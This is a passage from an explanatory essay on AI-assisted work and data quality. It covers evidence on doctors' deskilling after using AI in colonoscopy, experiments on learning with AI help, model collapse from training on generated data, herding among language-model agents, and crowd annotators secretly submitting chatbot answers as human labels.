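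The Polish researchers later described their work as "hypothesis-generating", which is fair. A before-and-after comparison of 19 doctors is a good reason to investigate further, but it can't show that AI caused the fall.

### What later studies found

Tom Andre Pedersen's team in Norway followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The team measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

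| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But for the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. AI hadn't noticeably helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it.

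Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect could be real but temporary. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors who performed some colonoscopies with AI and some without over three years, much as the Polish doctors did. Their unaided detection rate did not fall, and doctors who started with high rates continued to improve. The study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). However, the study was not randomised, and three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a loss caused by AI. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the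 Japanese researchers say that the studies so far differ too much for a firm conclusion.

Any loss of skill also has to be weighed against the benefit of the software. Budzyń and colleagues worry that earlier trials exaggerated this benefit, because the doctors in them worked both with and without AI and may have become worse at working without it. A trial that compares whole hospitals largely avoids this problem. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes one with more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the American veterans' health system. Detection rose by four percentage points at sites that adopted AI and fell slightly at those that didn't. The Polish study's evidence of harm isn't strong enough to justify giving up a tool like that to protect a skill.

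### Practising without AI

In a response to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that "skill reallocation" may be a better name for the change than deskilling. A doctor who trusts the software to spot growths can spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. This shift is harmless as long as the doctor can still cope when the software fails or is unavailable. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it.

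Keeping records is better supported than scheduling practice. None of these studies tested whether scheduled practice preserves skill, and Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo for *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) that there is "no established solution" to deskilling. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did almost half their colonoscopies without it. If their skills really declined, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Unaided periods can still reveal a decline if someone compares the results.

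There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning or trying in the first place. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading. After 10 to 15 minutes with AI, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Lenharo describes a trial at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task and then took a quiz on what they had learned. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50%, and those without one averaged 67%.

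How people use AI help seems to affect how well they later perform without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which school students practised mathematics with AI. Unrestricted help lowered their later unaided scores, but an AI tutor designed to guide them largely avoided this harm. The same overview cites a study that found immediate benefits from AI and no later loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was removed, though weaker solvers may have asked more often.

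The safest policy for a labelling project is to have new annotators learn the task before they see a model's suggestions. People who learn the job by approving the model's answers may never develop the ability to spot its mistakes, an ability that experienced annotators may or may not lose.

### When models train on other models' outputs

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that can occur when each new model trains on the outputs of the previous one. A simple case shows why it happens. Suppose a computer draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them, draws 100 numbers from the new curve, and so on. The variance measures how widely the numbers spread, and on average it shrinks by 1% a round:

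Expected variance after t rounds = original variance × (1 − 1/100)^t

The spread shrinks because the computer measures it around the sample's own average, which is always at least as close to the sampled numbers as the true centre is. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is about 37% of the original. A few runs that keep much more variance pull this figure up, and the median run keeps only about 13%. Unusual values disappear first, because a value missing from one sample becomes less likely in the next. A standard correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance, stops the expected variance from shrinking, but most runs still lose variety.

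Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained successive versions of a small language model, each on text generated by the one before. Given a passage about medieval church building, the ninth version produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When they kept 10% of the original human text in each round, performance declined only slightly.

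Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They proved that in a simple prediction task, the error grows without limit if each round's data replace the previous round's, but stays below a fixed limit if the new data are added to all the earlier data. Experiments with models of text, images and molecules showed the same contrast.

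To illustrate their point with the bell curve, suppose the computer keeps every number it has drawn, including the original 100, and adds 100 new ones each round.

| Rounds | Expected variance, latest 100 numbers only | Expected variance, all numbers kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98.4% |

After 100 rounds, only 1% of the numbers come from the original curve. That is enough because most of the others come from curves close to it, and each new batch has less influence on the growing total.

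Keeping all the data makes each round of training larger and more expensive. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan and colleagues tested a compromise in which the data accumulate but each model trains on a fixed-size sample. Performance got worse slowly instead of collapsing. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) proves, also for a simplified prediction task, that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is consistent with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because an error can stay within a limit and still be higher than with human data alone.

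The danger comes from machine-made data that nobody has checked against anything outside the model. The simple loops add no new information, whereas in Meta's image-labelling loops people or trained verifiers rejected bad masks. These results therefore do not show that all machine-made data are harmful.

Models can also lose variety without retraining, by copying each other. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models recommend songs based on their lyrics. When the models could see how often earlier copies had recommended each song, their choices shifted from those they made independently about nine times as much as people's did in a similar experiment. The comparison is rough because the songs and tasks differed. More capable models were also less influenced by the earlier recommendations. Still, AI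 judges should give their verdicts before seeing one another's.

### Machine answers sold as human labels

Keeping human data works as a safeguard only if people actually produced the data. Online annotators often earn a fixed amount per task, so they can earn more per hour by pasting the question into a chatbot. The project then pays for a human judgement but gets a model's answer, perhaps from the same model the judgement was meant to check.

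Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West made the best-known early estimate of how many crowd workers use language models in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They asked 44 workers to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. A larger follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated the figure at about 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. In a 2025 study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 34% of participants from an online platform said they had used language models to answer open-ended survey questions.

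These figures all come from writing tasks, where a chatbot saves the most effort. They don't show how often people use one to choose a label, such as "rude" or "not rude", and a label contains no prose to check for signs of a chatbot. The 2023 estimates were made soon after ChatGPT's release, so they are a poor guide to current use.

Even moderate hidden AI use by annotators can make an audit overstate a model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 80% of items, and a project checks it against labels from people who never make mistakes. The measured accuracy is 80%. If 30% of the labels are secretly the model's own answers, the model agrees with all of those and with 80% of the rest, so its measured accuracy rises to 86% (0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 80%) and the audit misses 30% of its errors. Adding more annotators from the same source would not help if they used the same model.

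In the follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, asking workers not to use language models and making the models harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. However, summaries from workers who had been asked not to use AI contained fewer of the essential keywords. Ordinary attention checks offer little protection. Westwood (2025) built an AI survey-taker that passed 99.8% of them.

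Projects should also record who gave each label, whether they had seen a suggestion, and which version of which model produced any suggestion. The evidence for this is indirect, since no experiment described here tested record-keeping by itself, but a developer who wants to keep human data in the training mix has to know which data are human. The records also let developers remove labels later if a model turns out to have been biased.

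AI use that workers hide doesn't appear in such records. For the few hundred labels in an audit sample, it is worth paying people by the hour to work on a computer without access to a chatbot. As with any audit sample, some of these workers should be people who have never worked with the model.
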